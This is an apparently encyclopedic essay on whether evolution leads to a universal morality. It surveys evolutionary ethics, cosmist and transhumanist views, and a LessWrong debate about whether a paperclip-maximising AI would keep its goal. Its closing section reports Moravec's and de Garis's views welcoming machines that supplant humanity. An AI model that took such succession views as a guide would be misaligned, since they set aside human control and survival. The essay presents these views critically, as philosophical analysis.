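# Does evolution lead to a universal morality? The claim, its cosmist and transhumanist forms, and the objections

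## What evolution selects, and what would make a morality universal

Biologists and psychologists ask how natural selection gave human beings a moral sense. Evolutionary ethics is the more ambitious project of deriving moral standards from evolution, and some of its defenders think those standards would hold for any mind, human or not. A writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, stated this position around 1 February 2011: "any concept of universal morality must be evolutionary". He added that the idea was widespread among systems theorists, transhumanists (who hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits) and cosmists (who hold that intelligent life should spread through the universe and transform it), but he named nobody who held it.

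The author appears to be Jacob Cannell, who writes under the username jacob_cannell and has said he wants to become posthuman. Three linked pieces of evidence support this: the speaker later referred readers to his own first post on the site, a comment of 1 February in the same discussion links to an essay called *Dreams of AIXI*, and a critic of that essay calls its writer Jacob.

The exchange took place in the comments on *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a summary of the philosopher's 2010 paper on the prospect of machines that design ever more intelligent machines. The commenters were arguing about a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. One of them held that such a machine could learn exactly where its goal came from and still want paperclips, just as people know that evolution shaped their values but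 have not started to put reproduction above everything else. Cannell countered with the example of a priest who reads a good deal, loses his faith and comes out with different values. He then made his claim about universal morality, adding that "we do value evolution in and of itself". The other commenter replied that human morality only roughly approximates what fitness would require. In his next answer, Cannell took the claim to mean that minds that plan infinitely far ahead would all end up behaving alike, whatever they wanted, which is quite different from valuing evolution for its own sake.

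### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection needs three conditions. The members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must tend to inherit the differences (heredity), and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves (differential reproduction). Suppose some beetles on brown soil are green and others brown, the young take their parents' colour, and birds find the green ones more easily. The brown share of the population will then tend to grow. If all the beetles were brown, there would be no colour differences for selection to act on. If the young took their colour at random, the birds would change the proportions in this year's population but not in next year's. If the birds hunted by smell, colour would not affect which beetles were eaten, and the proportions would change only by chance.

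Fitness, as the word is used here, is the expected long-run reproductive success of a type relative to its rivals. The type may be a gene, an organism, a custom or a kind of agent. The simplest case takes two types that breed true. If one makes up a share p of the population and leaves w₁ offspring per member, while the other leaves w₂, then the first type's share in the next generation is

p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂).

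Only the ratio of w₁ to w₂ matters, so doubling both changes nothing. A small advantage is enough if it lasts. A type that starts at 1 per cent of the population and leaves 5 per cent more offspring than its rival passes 50 per cent after about 95 generations and 99 per cent after about 189.

The word "expected" matters because chance also affects how many children an individual has. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor has more children but was not fitter. The word "long-run" matters because a type can have a high average growth factor and still shrink. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and a type doubles in each good year and falls to two fifths of its number in each bad one. Its yearly growth factor averages 1.2, but it loses a fifth of its number every two years (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), so a type that holds steady will replace it.

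This arithmetic involves no goal. When biologists say that selection "favours" a trait, they mean that its bearers left more descendants under the conditions of the time. If conditions change, the favoured trait may change too. A defence against an antibiotic can help a bacterium while the drug is present and burden it afterwards. The outcome also need not be good for the population as a whole. Forest trees spend much of their growth on trunks because a short tree among tall ones gets little light, although they would all get as much light if they all stayed short.

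Cosmist writers often see a direction in evolution. *Dreams of AIXI* describes a "telic evolutionary arrow" (telic means directed at an end) that runs from the Big Bang towards greater complexity, life, intelligence or computation. Such a trend could be real without anything aiming at it, but the three conditions do not by themselves imply it. Some cave fish have lost their eyes through descent with modification, and many parasites are simpler than their free-living ancestors.

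The conditions also don't require genes, so other things can meet them. For example, some bakeries in a town might let regular customers pay at the end of the month while others insist on cash. Each new branch copies its parent's rule and ordering program, and the bakeries that earn more open more branches. If giving credit is more profitable, the custom spreads, along with the firms that practise it and the program they happen to use. The resemblance to beetles is looser than it seems, since a baker can imitate a rival or change the rule overnight, and heredity weakens each time someone does. Still, scholars take the evolution of customs seriously. Nathan Cofnas (2020) devotes a chapter of *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* to power's role in spreading norms of helpful behaviour. The summary of Chalmers's paper mentions a deliberate version for programs, in which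 engineers would breed simple AIs through variation and selection in virtual worlds.

The same behaviour may be fit at one level and unfit at another. A celibate priest leaves no children, but the custom of celibacy can last for centuries if each generation of priests recruits and trains the next. So the claim that evolution favours some value is incomplete until we know whether genes, people, institutions or ideas are reproducing.

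### Three senses of "universal"

A morality may be universal in the sense that all societies have it. Whether such a morality exists is an empirical question. In a 2007 law review article, Paul Robinson, Robert Kurzban and Owen Jones reviewed studies and found that people share surprisingly similar intuitions against unprovoked physical harm, the taking of property and cheating in exchanges. They attributed this similarity to a specific evolved mechanism. *Defending a Social Learning Explanation*, a reply to the article, instead attributes the similarity to accumulated social learning, in which people have worked out similar rules and handed them down.

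In another sense, a morality is universal if all capable agents would reach it, whatever their origin. This is a prediction about minds in general, including minds that do not yet exist, so a survey of human societies could not confirm it alone. A morality may also be universal in that it is binding on all agents, meaning that each ought to follow it whether or not they know or care about it. This claim is about what agents have reason to do, so it could be true of a morality that nobody practised.

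None of these entails another. Every human society might forbid parents to abandon their infants because human infants are helpless for years, but an intelligent species that scattered thousands of eggs and never met its young would have little use for the rule. Unanimity would not make a custom binding either, since it would still have made sense to ask whether slavery was wrong if every society on Earth had approved of it. Cofnas distinguishes the origin of moral beliefs from their truth when he argues that genes and culture, evolving together, could have tracked a moral truth independent of anyone's mind but probably did not.

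Whether all highly capable agents would agree on a moral rule is a separate question from whether most societies hold it and whether it is binding. Any civilisation with enough mathematics will discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers, though most human societies never did, and a moral rule might likewise be discovered only by minds more capable than ours. Even if all such minds adopted the rule, that would not settle whether anyone had a duty to follow it. Strong chess players all fight for the centre of the board, but none of them is obliged to. A binding rule might also go unrecognised in most societies, or fail to motivate a very capable agent, since a man can fully understand that he ought to keep a promise and still break it.

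Impartiality, which concerns whose interests count, is a separate matter, though people often call an impartial morality "universal". According to the National Humanities Center's *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?* (2010), natural selection would not favour pure altruism over a selective altruism that benefits "my kind" or "our kind". If every society looked after its own members and distrusted outsiders, that partiality would be universal in the sense that all societies had it.

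### Four routes from evolution to a universal morality

Arguments from evolution to a universal morality differ in whether they concern terminal or instrumental values. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something the agent wants as a means to something else. Suppose a woman is saving for a bicycle so that she can ride to a lake and swim, simply because she loves swimming. The money and the bicycle are instrumental values for her, and swimming is a terminal one. If the lake were drained, she might stop saving, but she would still wish she could swim.

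In practice, the line between instrumental and terminal values is open to dispute. One commenter answered Cannell's example of the priest by saying that belief in God had been instrumental all along, and that the man's terminal values (being happy, helping people, understanding the universe) had survived his loss of faith. Cannell came to doubt the distinction itself. He argued that being happy from moment to moment covers a vast and changing range of mental states, so calling it the only terminal value makes everything worth discussing instrumental.

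The most direct route to a universal morality takes evolution itself as the standard of good. An act or institution is then good to the extent that it advances evolution or promotes what evolution favours. Cannell's remark that we value evolution in and of itself suggests this view, since it makes evolution a terminal value. Defenders who want a universal morality usually also want it to be binding, so they have to explain why an agent who doesn't care about evolution ought to serve it.

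An argument for a universal morality can also start from means, which agents with different goals may share. An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it counts the results of its actions. An owner who expects to stay for thirty years is more likely to plant an apple tree than a tenant who will leave in a month. An attractor is a state that a changing system approaches from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Cannell's second explanation was that long planning horizons draw all value systems towards one pattern of conduct, which is the attractor. *Dreams of AIXI* similarly predicts that any sufficiently powerful intelligence, whatever its goals, will simulate whole universes, because simulating is how it works out what to do. On this account, the paperclip maximiser still wants paperclips and shares only its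 instrumental values with everyone else. This convergence does not require reproduction or rivalry, since a solitary agent could reason its way to the same means.

Competition, by contrast, can change which ends are common without changing anyone's mind. Suppose one group of settlers wants to fill every valley it can reach and another is content with the valley it has. After some centuries, most settlers will probably descend from the first group and, if they are raised in its ways, will want what it wanted. Here the attractor is a state of the population, and selection works on terminal values. The prediction covers the agents who remain, but not quite all capable agents, since the contented settlers may have been just as clever. Beren Millidge's keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025 discussed this question for a world with many AI systems. He contrasted that world with one under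 a singleton, a single decision-making body able to prevent threats to its own rule, and said that people have almost no idea what a world with many AI systems would look like.

The remaining argument is based on cooperation. Agents who live together can often achieve more jointly than apart, but only if they do not attack, rob or cheat one another. Groups without rules against such conduct lose this benefit, so similar rules may arise repeatedly in groups with no common history. A contributor to a discussion on morals without God at the National Humanities Center (2010) traced the idea that morality promotes cooperation back to Darwin. He used it to explain why people judge conduct that does not affect them. He argued that everyone's well-being depends on the moral level of their society, even if the rich have more at stake than the poor in the rules of possession. The cooperation argument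 applies first to what all societies have in common. Extending it to all capable agents requires the further assumption that they too need partners whom they cannot simply overpower.

### Convergence by reflection

A related claim from the same discussion is that reflection alone would bring minds to the same ends, without the selection or shared means that these four claims rely on. The summary of Chalmers's paper briefly describes the older philosophical background. On Hume's view, values are independent of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could want anything. Kant's view implies that a more rational machine will have better values, and that its makers will have less power to fix those values in advance.

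One participant leaned towards Kant's side. He suspected that even a paperclip maximiser would converge on a universal morality if it had the right tools for philosophical reasoning. In his account, the machine is unsure what its maker meant by giving paperclips infinite value. It infers that the maker wanted paperclips to create economic value, economic value for profit, and profit as a member of humanity, which has aims of its own. By asking the reason for each goal, the machine moves away from paperclips. The participant thought this might lead all evolved agents to the same morality, so that the considered wishes of humans and of the "babyeaters", fictional aliens who eat their own young, might be no different.

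He also proposed a mechanism within a single mind, based on the inconsistent way people discount the future. Someone may prefer the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then choose the smaller one when it is close. He argued that if the short-sighted and far-sighted parts of a mind bargained with each other, the far-sighted parts would eventually win by exploiting these reversals. He expected the far-sighted parts of different minds to agree. Another commenter objected that consistent discounting prevents such reversals, but that you can't tell from it what the agent is trying to get. Someone else asked why two agents should come to want the same things if they had evolved under different fitness functions, which favor different traits.

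On this account, the machine's ultimate goals change because it has thought about them, even if it has no rivals and nothing to gain from cooperating. The participant did not expect this change in AIs that are bad at philosophical reflection, and he said his hypothesis was unlikely to be true.

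## The view that evolution itself sets the standard of good

Philosophers and biologists began defending versions of Cannell's claim in the nineteenth century, long before he did. Those who took evolution itself as the standard of good had to work out where it was heading.

### Spencer, Huxley and Waddington

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer wanted to put the rules of right conduct on a scientific basis. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that social evolution tends towards greater individualism, altruism and cooperation. He expected human nature to adapt to social life until what pleased each person also suited others, which would reconcile individualism with altruism. D. McGregor Means, in an 1880 review with the same title, mocked Spencer's confidence by quoting his claim that this is the type of nature "toward which progress cannot cease till it is reached".

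Spencer thought conduct became more evolved as it did more to sustain the lives of the agent, his children and his fellow citizens. He thought life was good because it normally brought more pleasure than pain. Pleasure is therefore his final standard, and he gives people reason to follow evolution only as long as it makes them happier.

The First World War weakened this kind of optimism. Farber (1994), in *The Temptations of Evolutionary Ethics*, wrote that progress seemed less inevitable to people who remembered trench warfare and mustard gas, but that a few prominent biologists later returned to evolutionary ethics. One was Julian Huxley, who helped develop the modern theory of evolution by natural selection. His grandfather, Thomas Henry Huxley, had rejected evolutionary ethics, but Julian believed that science could help settle what people ought to do.

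Julian Huxley divided evolution into a physical phase, a biological phase and a psychosocial phase, in which people use speech and writing to pass on what they have learned. According to Philosophy for Life's *Julian Huxley and evolutionary spirituality*, he saw evolution as moving towards greater complexity. In *Evolutionary ethics*, his Romanes Lecture at Oxford, Huxley (1943) held that it is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake, and to help individuals develop fully. The qualification about what people value is essential because new possibilities also include harmful ones, such as a new nerve poison. He later added that humans already determine the future direction of evolution on Earth, whether they want to or not.

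The biologist C. H. Waddington tried to show that moral judgements could be scientific statements. In a 1941 article in *Nature*, he rejected the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that "killing is evil" is merely a command not to kill. *Waddington, Science, and Ethics* (2019), an essay on the debate, quotes his preferred model for a moral judgement, the statement that you are an animal that must have 7 milligrams of vitamin C a day and should have 100. He also compared goodness to food. Someone who saw that diets differ between peoples might define food as whatever satisfies hunger, but a physiologist learns more by studying what food does in growth and development. Waddington wanted to study what goodness does in "progressive evolution" in the same way.

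Waddington (1960) developed the idea in *The Ethical Animal*. Humans evolve through social teaching as well as through genes, and he argued that this teaching depends on their capacity for ethical ideas. Ethical systems could then be better or worse at supporting it, and he called a belief "wise" if it did enough to help evolution advance. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky had objected that people will always question the wisdom of anything, including the direction of their own evolution. Waddington replied that evolutionary advance was wise by his definition, and that he was offering a test for beliefs about goodness, not a definition of goodness.

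That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A person can agree that a belief helps evolution advance and still ask why that is a reason to hold it. The vitamin example avoids the question only because nearly everyone wants to be healthy. The comparison with food is also strained. A diet can support a child's growth because that growth has a normal course, and Waddington needed evolution to have one too. *Waddington, Science, and Ethics* points out that his notion of progressive evolution is no longer widely accepted. *Evolution to Autonomy* also objects that a general direction would be too vague to be useful even if we could discern it. Knowing that complexity tends to increase wouldn't help a town decide between a school and a hospital.

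### Principia Cybernetica and the value of survival

Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn founded the Principia Cybernetica Project in 1990 to build a philosophy on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. They published it with Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, as a web of linked essays. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ethics*, Heylighen and Turchin began by conceding that nobody can derive values from facts about nature, because people are ultimately free to choose their own goals.

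However, people whose goals are incompatible with survival will disappear, and their goals will usually disappear too. Heylighen and Turchin wrote that no law of nature forbids suicide, but that the world will continue without those who choose it and will quickly forget them. Anyone who wants to avoid this has a reason to value survival, whatever else they value. This argument for survival starts from a wish, so it does not depend on nature commanding anyone to survive.

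All three built on this in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values*. They took survival as the primary value, then widened it to fitness to include reproduction. They defined fitness as the probability that our genes or memes (ideas and customs that people copy from one another) will still exist in future generations. They then appealed to the Red Queen principle, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Rivals keep innovating, so anyone who stops will eventually lose to them. Survival therefore requires continual development, and the ultimate good becomes the continuation of evolution itself, which means avoiding dead ends and gaining in intelligence, organisation and mastery over the universe.

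Heylighen and Turchin concluded that people who want to survive must do everything to maximise their chances of survival, which is a stronger conclusion than their premises allow. Selection removes goals that stop their holders from surviving, but it doesn't by itself rank the goals that are left. A violinist who eats well and pays her rent can survive without maximising her chances of survival. Their best reply is the Red Queen argument that if her rivals devote every spare hour to getting ahead, she may eventually lose her living to them.

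How much this proves depends on how fierce the competition is. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same body plan for hundreds of millions of years. Competition can also force change without favouring intelligence, as it did in parasites.

The group expected the greatest happiness of the greatest number to coincide largely with the fitness of humanity. Selection shaped human needs and feelings, so they treated happiness as a sign that people are meeting their basic evolutionary needs. They made an exception for happiness that could not last. If opioid drugs could make everyone perfectly happy today but society could not sustain it, evolutionary values would favour long-term survival. They also suggested finding out which features of societies go with high average happiness. Their list included wealth, health, security, freedom and equality, and they thought it remarkably similar to the values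 behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The Principia Cybernetica group also did not want people to copy what had worked in the past. Mice breed fast and die young, which suits an environment where death is likely and resources are plentiful, while elephants breed slowly and live long, which suits a safer environment that can support only so many. Principia Cybernetica Web argues that modern society increasingly resembles the elephants' environment, so people should have fewer children and spend longer developing themselves. Genetic evolution also favoured selfishness and nepotism, whereas a human society needs rules such as "thou shalt not steal". It would therefore be unfair to accuse the group of telling everyone to have as many babies as possible. They avoided that advice by also counting the survival of culture, but this left them with several things to preserve. They admitted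 that reconciling the survival and development of the individual, society and the planet was their main remaining problem.

### Immortality in The Cybernetic Manifesto

In the *Cybernetic Manifesto*, dated October 1989 and published on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn held that evolution advances by metasystem transitions, in which separate systems join under a new level of control, as cells did when they formed multicellular organisms. Their ethics requires each of us to preserve the species and the ecosystem and to maximise the potential for further integration and evolution. They held that individuals choose their own supreme goals, but they saw the will to immortality as a common denominator in the world's ethical and religious teachings.

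Religions promised immortality to the soul, and artists and scientists hope to live on through their contributions. "Cybernetic immortality" would preserve the organisation of a person's mind even if the material it was made of changed. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetic Immortality* describes how a computer system might work so closely with its user that it learned to anticipate the user's every reaction, and then carry on after the user's body died.

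The argument for making immortality an evolutionary goal rests on a difference between genes and culture. In genetic evolution, death is useful because new genes are tested in new bodies, and the old bodies have to make room. In cultural evolution, new ideas come from human brains, so each death destroys a source of ideas along with most of what the person had learned. Turchin and Joslyn called this loss "an evolutionary absurdity". They did not address the possibility that old minds, like old bodies, can stand in the way of new ones, for example by holding academic posts for centuries. They expected immortal people to change, perhaps until they differed from us as much as we differ from viruses, but it is hard to see how the original person would then have survived.

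They thought only a small part of humanity would choose to integrate into immortal "super-beings", while the rest lived on as "human plankton". The integrated part would control the universe, since only immortal creatures could conquer outer space. Integration had to be voluntary, partly because individuals' creative freedom drives cultural evolution, and a totalitarian society that suppressed it would reach a dead end.

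### Organised complexity as a value

Heylighen later became more critical of evolutionary ethics. In *Ethics and Complexity* (2019), he and the philosopher Clément Vidal included it among the standard frameworks whose limitations they set out to show. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye sought an ethics that a human, a robot or an extraterrestrial could apply to any object in the universe. They proposed that organised complexity, which evolution can produce, is valuable in itself, whether or not it helps anything to survive.

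Their definition of it comes from computer science. Suppose a string of 0s and 1s, *s*, describes an object. The Kolmogorov complexity of *s* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The logical depth of *s*, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is the time this shortest program takes to run. An object can be high in one and low in the other, as a comparison of a crystal, a random string and a genome shows.

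| Object | Shortest program | Running time | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect crystal | Short: describe one unit and repeat it | Brief | Low |
| Random string | About as long as the string: copy it out | Brief | Low |
| Genome | Shorter than the genome, if it has hidden order | Probably long | Probably high |

Vidal and Delahaye's example of a deep string is the first million digits of π, which a short program can produce only by a long calculation. The genome is a less certain case. They treated variation, inheritance and selection as a kind of algorithm whose results living things store. But a genome that was just a list of accidents would be as shallow as a series of coin tosses, because the shortest program for producing it would copy it out. Age alone does not make an object deep either, since a pebble can lie on a beach for a million years and still be shallow. They argued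 that energy is also a poor substitute for depth, because making an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy and the ingot is still simple.

Under the theory, agents should preserve organised complexity, increase it, and promote whatever does either. A mathematician who proves a theorem adds to organised complexity. Publishing the theorem makes it less likely to be lost, founding a library protects many such works, and helping a government that funds libraries promotes that protection. Destroying the last copy of a book is worse than destroying one of a hundred, and endangered species deserve special care for the same reason.

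When benefits fall on different people or places, the theory needs a rule for combining them. Suppose one policy would give two regions depths of 10 and 2, while another would give each a depth of 5. The first policy ranks higher when adding the depths (12 against 10) or counting only the deepest region. The second ranks higher when multiplying the depths (25 against 20) or counting only the worst-off region. Vidal and Delahaye described these four rules and a fifth, which measures the depth of everything taken together and so counts duplicates roughly once. They did not choose among the rules, and noted that utilitarians face the same problem with happiness.

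They also conceded that applying their standard strictly would at first sight value a genius above an average person. They proposed giving everyone equal rights, since this seemed most compatible with democracy and therefore with "global social efficiency". Their case for equality thus depends on a prediction about which arrangements make society more efficient. Their case for democracy was similarly conditional. They wrote that totalitarian societies would be preferable if they were better at preserving and creating complexity, though they believed democracies were better at it.

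No general procedure can calculate logical depth exactly, so agents would have to approximate it. Zenil considers uncomputability an advantage in a global ethical framework because it leaves the direction open-ended, and he would use restricted versions for more immediate decisions. A larger difficulty is that even if any agent could apply the standard, capable agents might not all adopt it or be bound by it, since an agent can measure something without caring about it.

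### Tyler's yardstick

Tim Tyler, a commenter on LessWrong, proposed ranking moral systems by how likely they are to exist in the universe. He thought a system that had died out might be interesting, but that being good was generally not much use if you were dead. He denied that his view amounted to "might is right", since birds of paradise are often more beautiful than mighty. He also noted that unrelated cultures share moral ideas, and thought that if many systems eventually reached one optimum, that would be good grounds for believing in objective moral truth. He expected advanced systems to agree on many things, though not on everything, and admitted that he did not know which moral systems nature favoured.

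A critic replied that moral progress was inevitable by this standard and had nothing to do with what he valued. Tyler answered that evolution can go backwards, for instance under heavy radiation or frequent meteorite impacts. This answers the objection only if the standard applies to the whole universe, because the systems that survive in an irradiated region are still the ones suited to conditions there. Tyler also argued that nature produced people and their values, so those values probably match what nature favours in a number of cases. That is plausible, but it gives people a reason to welcome what nature favours only where they already value it.

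"More likely to exist" also needs a method of counting. Suppose one creed has a billion followers for a century and another has ten thousand followers for ten thousand years. Which one is more likely to exist depends on whether we count followers or years.

### Which measure of evolution?

The same difficulty arises when we compare a bacterium with a human. Bacteria come out ahead if we count individuals, since one person's gut holds far more of them than there are people on Earth. One of Tyler's critics made a similar point about mass, noting that humans, with all their crops and domesticated animals, account for less than 2 per cent of the Earth's living matter.

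Bacteria and humans have survived equally long, because both descend in an unbroken line from the same early life. Bacteria will probably outlast humans, since some could live through a catastrophe that killed every large animal. Humans are more complex and more intelligent. Neither is clearly fitter, because fitness compares a type with its rivals, and people and gut bacteria mostly do not compete with each other.

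Someone could choose complexity or intelligence because it puts humans at the top, but then the standard would come from a prior preference for humans. Spencer could reply that a human life contains more activity and pleasure than a bacterium's, which is a good reason to rank it higher but relies on the value of pleasure. Huxley could say that bacteria never entered the psychosocial phase, but he would still have to show that a later phase is better. Waddington can avoid the objection more easily, because his test compares ethical beliefs and bacteria have none. He would still need to know what counts as an advance when one culture is more populous and another more inventive.

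The Principia Cybernetica group can argue that the measures agree in the long run. Turchin and Joslyn accepted that simple organisms make up most living matter, and they pictured life as a pyramid that grows taller as its base widens. They cared about the top because control lies there. They could add that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so only life intelligent enough to leave, or life that travels with it, can survive indefinitely. This is the best reply because it gives anyone who values survival a reason to value intelligence. But intelligence also gives a species new ways to destroy itself, and bacteria could survive the move too, since any human crew would carry them in their guts.

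Vidal and Delahaye can say that they chose organised complexity and that the human has more of it. They acknowledged that other conceptions of complexity might lead to somewhat different results. Tyler could answer that his measure applies only to moral systems, but he would still have to decide whether to count their followers or their years.

Another option is to give up ranking species. Felis, in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* (2009), argued that what benefits an organism's fitness is what has intrinsic value to that organism. On this view, a bacterium's good is good for the bacterium, which doesn't settle whether it matters more or less than a person's. Felis held that kin selection and reciprocal altruism can extend what an organism values to include some others, and that in humans cultural selection extends it, at least in a certain respect, to every other human.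 This avoids having to choose a measure for all life, but the morality it supports is for human beings, and a mind with a different history would have no obvious reason to share it.

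## What cosmists and transhumanists say about evolution and value

Cannell's remark that his idea was widespread is fairly accurate for systems theorists such as Turchin and Joslyn. It is harder to test for transhumanists and cosmists, who have no common doctrine. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2024) describes transhumanism as a movement with too many lineages and splits to define simply, and notes that some of its most influential thinkers reject the name. Cosmists are just as varied, and include a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian, a rocket pioneer and several AI researchers.

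Many of these writers believe that evolution has a direction. Cannell made the stronger claim that evolution itself sets the standard of good. Someone who believes only the first claim can still judge the destination by a standard taken from religion or from the value of happiness, and so could object if evolution turned out to favour something cruel. Anyone who accepts Cannell's claim would have to welcome the cruelty.

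### The Russian cosmists and blind nature

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a librarian and a devout Orthodox Christian whose followers published his main work, *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, after his death. He saw nature as a blind force that gives life to children and takes it from their parents. Fedorov found this replacement of one generation by the next, on which natural selection usually depends, morally intolerable. He thought people owe their lives to the dead and have a duty to repay them by using science to resurrect every ancestor.

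He wanted to begin with practical matters. Russia suffered a severe famine in 1891, and reports that Americans had tried to make rain with explosives impressed him. He proposed that armies use their weapons to control the weather. People would then learn to control their own bodies and defeat death, and the resurrected generations would settle other planets when the Earth ran out of room.

Fedorov also held that in human beings nature begins to know and govern itself. Julian Huxley later said something similar, but he wanted people to continue evolution, whereas Fedorov wanted them to undo much of what it had done. Fedorov distrusted the idea of progress because it lets each generation feel superior to the parents it displaces. He based his moral standard on Christianity and on what children owe their parents, so if he had learned that evolution favours those who forget the dead, he would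 have counted that against evolution.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), who worked out how a rocket's final speed depends on its fuel and exhaust, studied as a teenager in a library where Fedorov worked. In *The Monism of the Universe* (1925), he argued that every atom can feel. An atom in a stone feels next to nothing, while an atom in the brain of a happy being shares its happiness. When that being dies, the atom eventually passes into other bodies and does not notice the time in between. If one in ten living brains is miserable, and an atom is equally likely to end up in any of them, it will on average spend about a tenth of its conscious existence in misery. Tsiolkovsky concluded that every atom has a selfish reason to want a universe without miserable creatures.

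He expected older civilisations to have acted on this already by settling most habitable planets with their own kind, sparing those planets the long suffering of natural evolution. He thought they had left Earth alone, as a rare exception, because life that evolved separately might offer something new. Where mature beings found only primitive life, he expected them to end it painlessly. He also wanted society to stop people it judged defective from having children.

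Tsiolkovsky therefore believed in a morality that all capable agents would reach. But they would reach it by understanding what atoms feel, and would use it to cut natural selection short. Nobody has found evidence that atoms feel anything. Even if they do, an atom carries no memories from one body to the next, so it is unclear why a person should care about the future of her atoms as if it were her own. The theory is also dangerous, since it allows the most powerful beings to decide whose lives are too imperfect to continue.

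### Evolution as a path towards the good

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, rejects the transhumanist label but has probably done more than anyone to popularize transhumanist ideas. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divided the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of human and machine intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. He argued that the process speeds up because each stage produces the tools for the next. He kept the six epochs in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

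Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves towards greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Religions have described God as having these qualities without limit, so he concluded that evolution moves towards God without ever arriving. He is claiming that evolution tends towards good, but he does not get his idea of good from evolution. He already counts love and beauty as divine, and would hardly have said that evolution moves towards God if it only produced better parasites. The evidence for his list is also uneven. Engineers can measure how much computing a dollar buys, which has grown enormously, but nobody has a comparable measure for love.

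The futurist John Smart has a more detailed theory of why such a trend might exist. In an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, Smart distinguishes evolutionary processes, which are experimental and unpredictable, from developmental ones, which reliably arrive at the same result. Identical twins, for example, have different fingerprints but both go through puberty. Some cosmologists think that universes reproduce. If they are right, Smart argues, selection among universes could have given ours a course of development, and civilisations everywhere would pass through similar stages.

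He thinks these civilisations also become more ethical. In his view, selection favours well-built networks over individuals and groups, and the ethics and empathy that hold a network together grow as it becomes more complex. He cites Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* as evidence that people have become more constrained towards good over history. He expects life after biology to be more ethical and empathic than biological life could be. But he admits there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

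Smart supports the theory by comparing a civilisation to a growing organism, since adults are more stable and predictable than children. The comparison doesn't establish anything about ethics, because a habitual bully is predictable too. In the comments, a reader called Alex asked what Smart meant by a network and what evidence connected it with accepted evolutionary theory. He also pointed out that western Europe took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart replied that Rome's fall was mainly the end of a particular set of organisations and priorities, and that the network itself declined little. That may be true, but it is hard to say what would count against the theory if the collapse of an empire doesn't.

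A belief like Smart's can affect what people do. From 1999, the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev used a radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars. He consulted few people, because he believed that anyone able to receive the messages would be morally better than humans. Smart had some sympathy with this belief, but he agreed with the writer David Brin that an international debate should take place before anyone sends more messages.

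In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel adopted the name of the older Russian cosmist movement and proposed joy, growth and choice as basic values. He expected people to merge with technology in a new phase of human evolution, and new ethical systems to emerge from it. However, he offered the three values as principles to live by, without claiming that evolution proved them. They can also conflict. Someone who chooses to stay as she is puts choice ahead of growth, and the history of life does not show which should take priority.

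Goertzel came closer to Cannell in a published dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. Goertzel called the goal of filling the universe with paperclips or something equally pointless "out of sync with the Cosmos", meaning that a system allowed to evolve in close coordination with the rest of the universe would be very unlikely to arrive at it. A commenter answered that a machine already built to maximise paperclips would have no reason to give up that goal, since doing so would leave fewer paperclips. Both could be right, because Goertzel was talking about goals that develop over time and the commenter about a goal engineers had fixed in advance. A machine's goals would then depend on how people build it.

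### Machines as humanity's heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to take over from genes. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that people already depend on a huge store of information outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Human beings still have to maintain this culture, but he thought that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, it will be able to pass from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", a phrase he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began with clay crystals and that genes later replaced them.

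In Moravec's account, competition continues after the takeover. His 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* describes organisations of robots spreading through space until little undeveloped territory is left. Success then depends on using matter and space in ever more refined ways. In a magazine interview excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he described minds in cyberspace that compete "by causing their way of thinking to be more pervasive". This matches the definition of fitness well, with ways of thinking as the types that spread.

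Moravec nevertheless welcomed these machines, though for a different reason: he thought of them as children. He argued in 1995 that most people would starve if humanity tried to reverse the evolution of technology. His alternative, as recorded by Elon University, was that people could change themselves and also build "robot children" suited to the new conditions. He thought little need be lost when humans faded away, because their heirs could remember almost everything about them. But his own account of the competition gives reason to doubt this. If the ways of thinking that spread are those best at spreading, the heirs will keep their memories of humanity only as long as those memories are useful or easy to store, whatever their human parents wanted.

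In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a conflict over whether to build "artilects", machines with intellects vastly greater than ours. He called those who want to build them "Cosmists" and those who think the risk of extermination is too great "Terrans", and he feared that a war between the two would kill billions. (Cannell used "Cosmist" differently, for what he thought every far-sighted mind would become.) De Garis sympathized with both sides but leaned towards the Cosmists. He thought halting evolution at the human level would be a cosmic tragedy.

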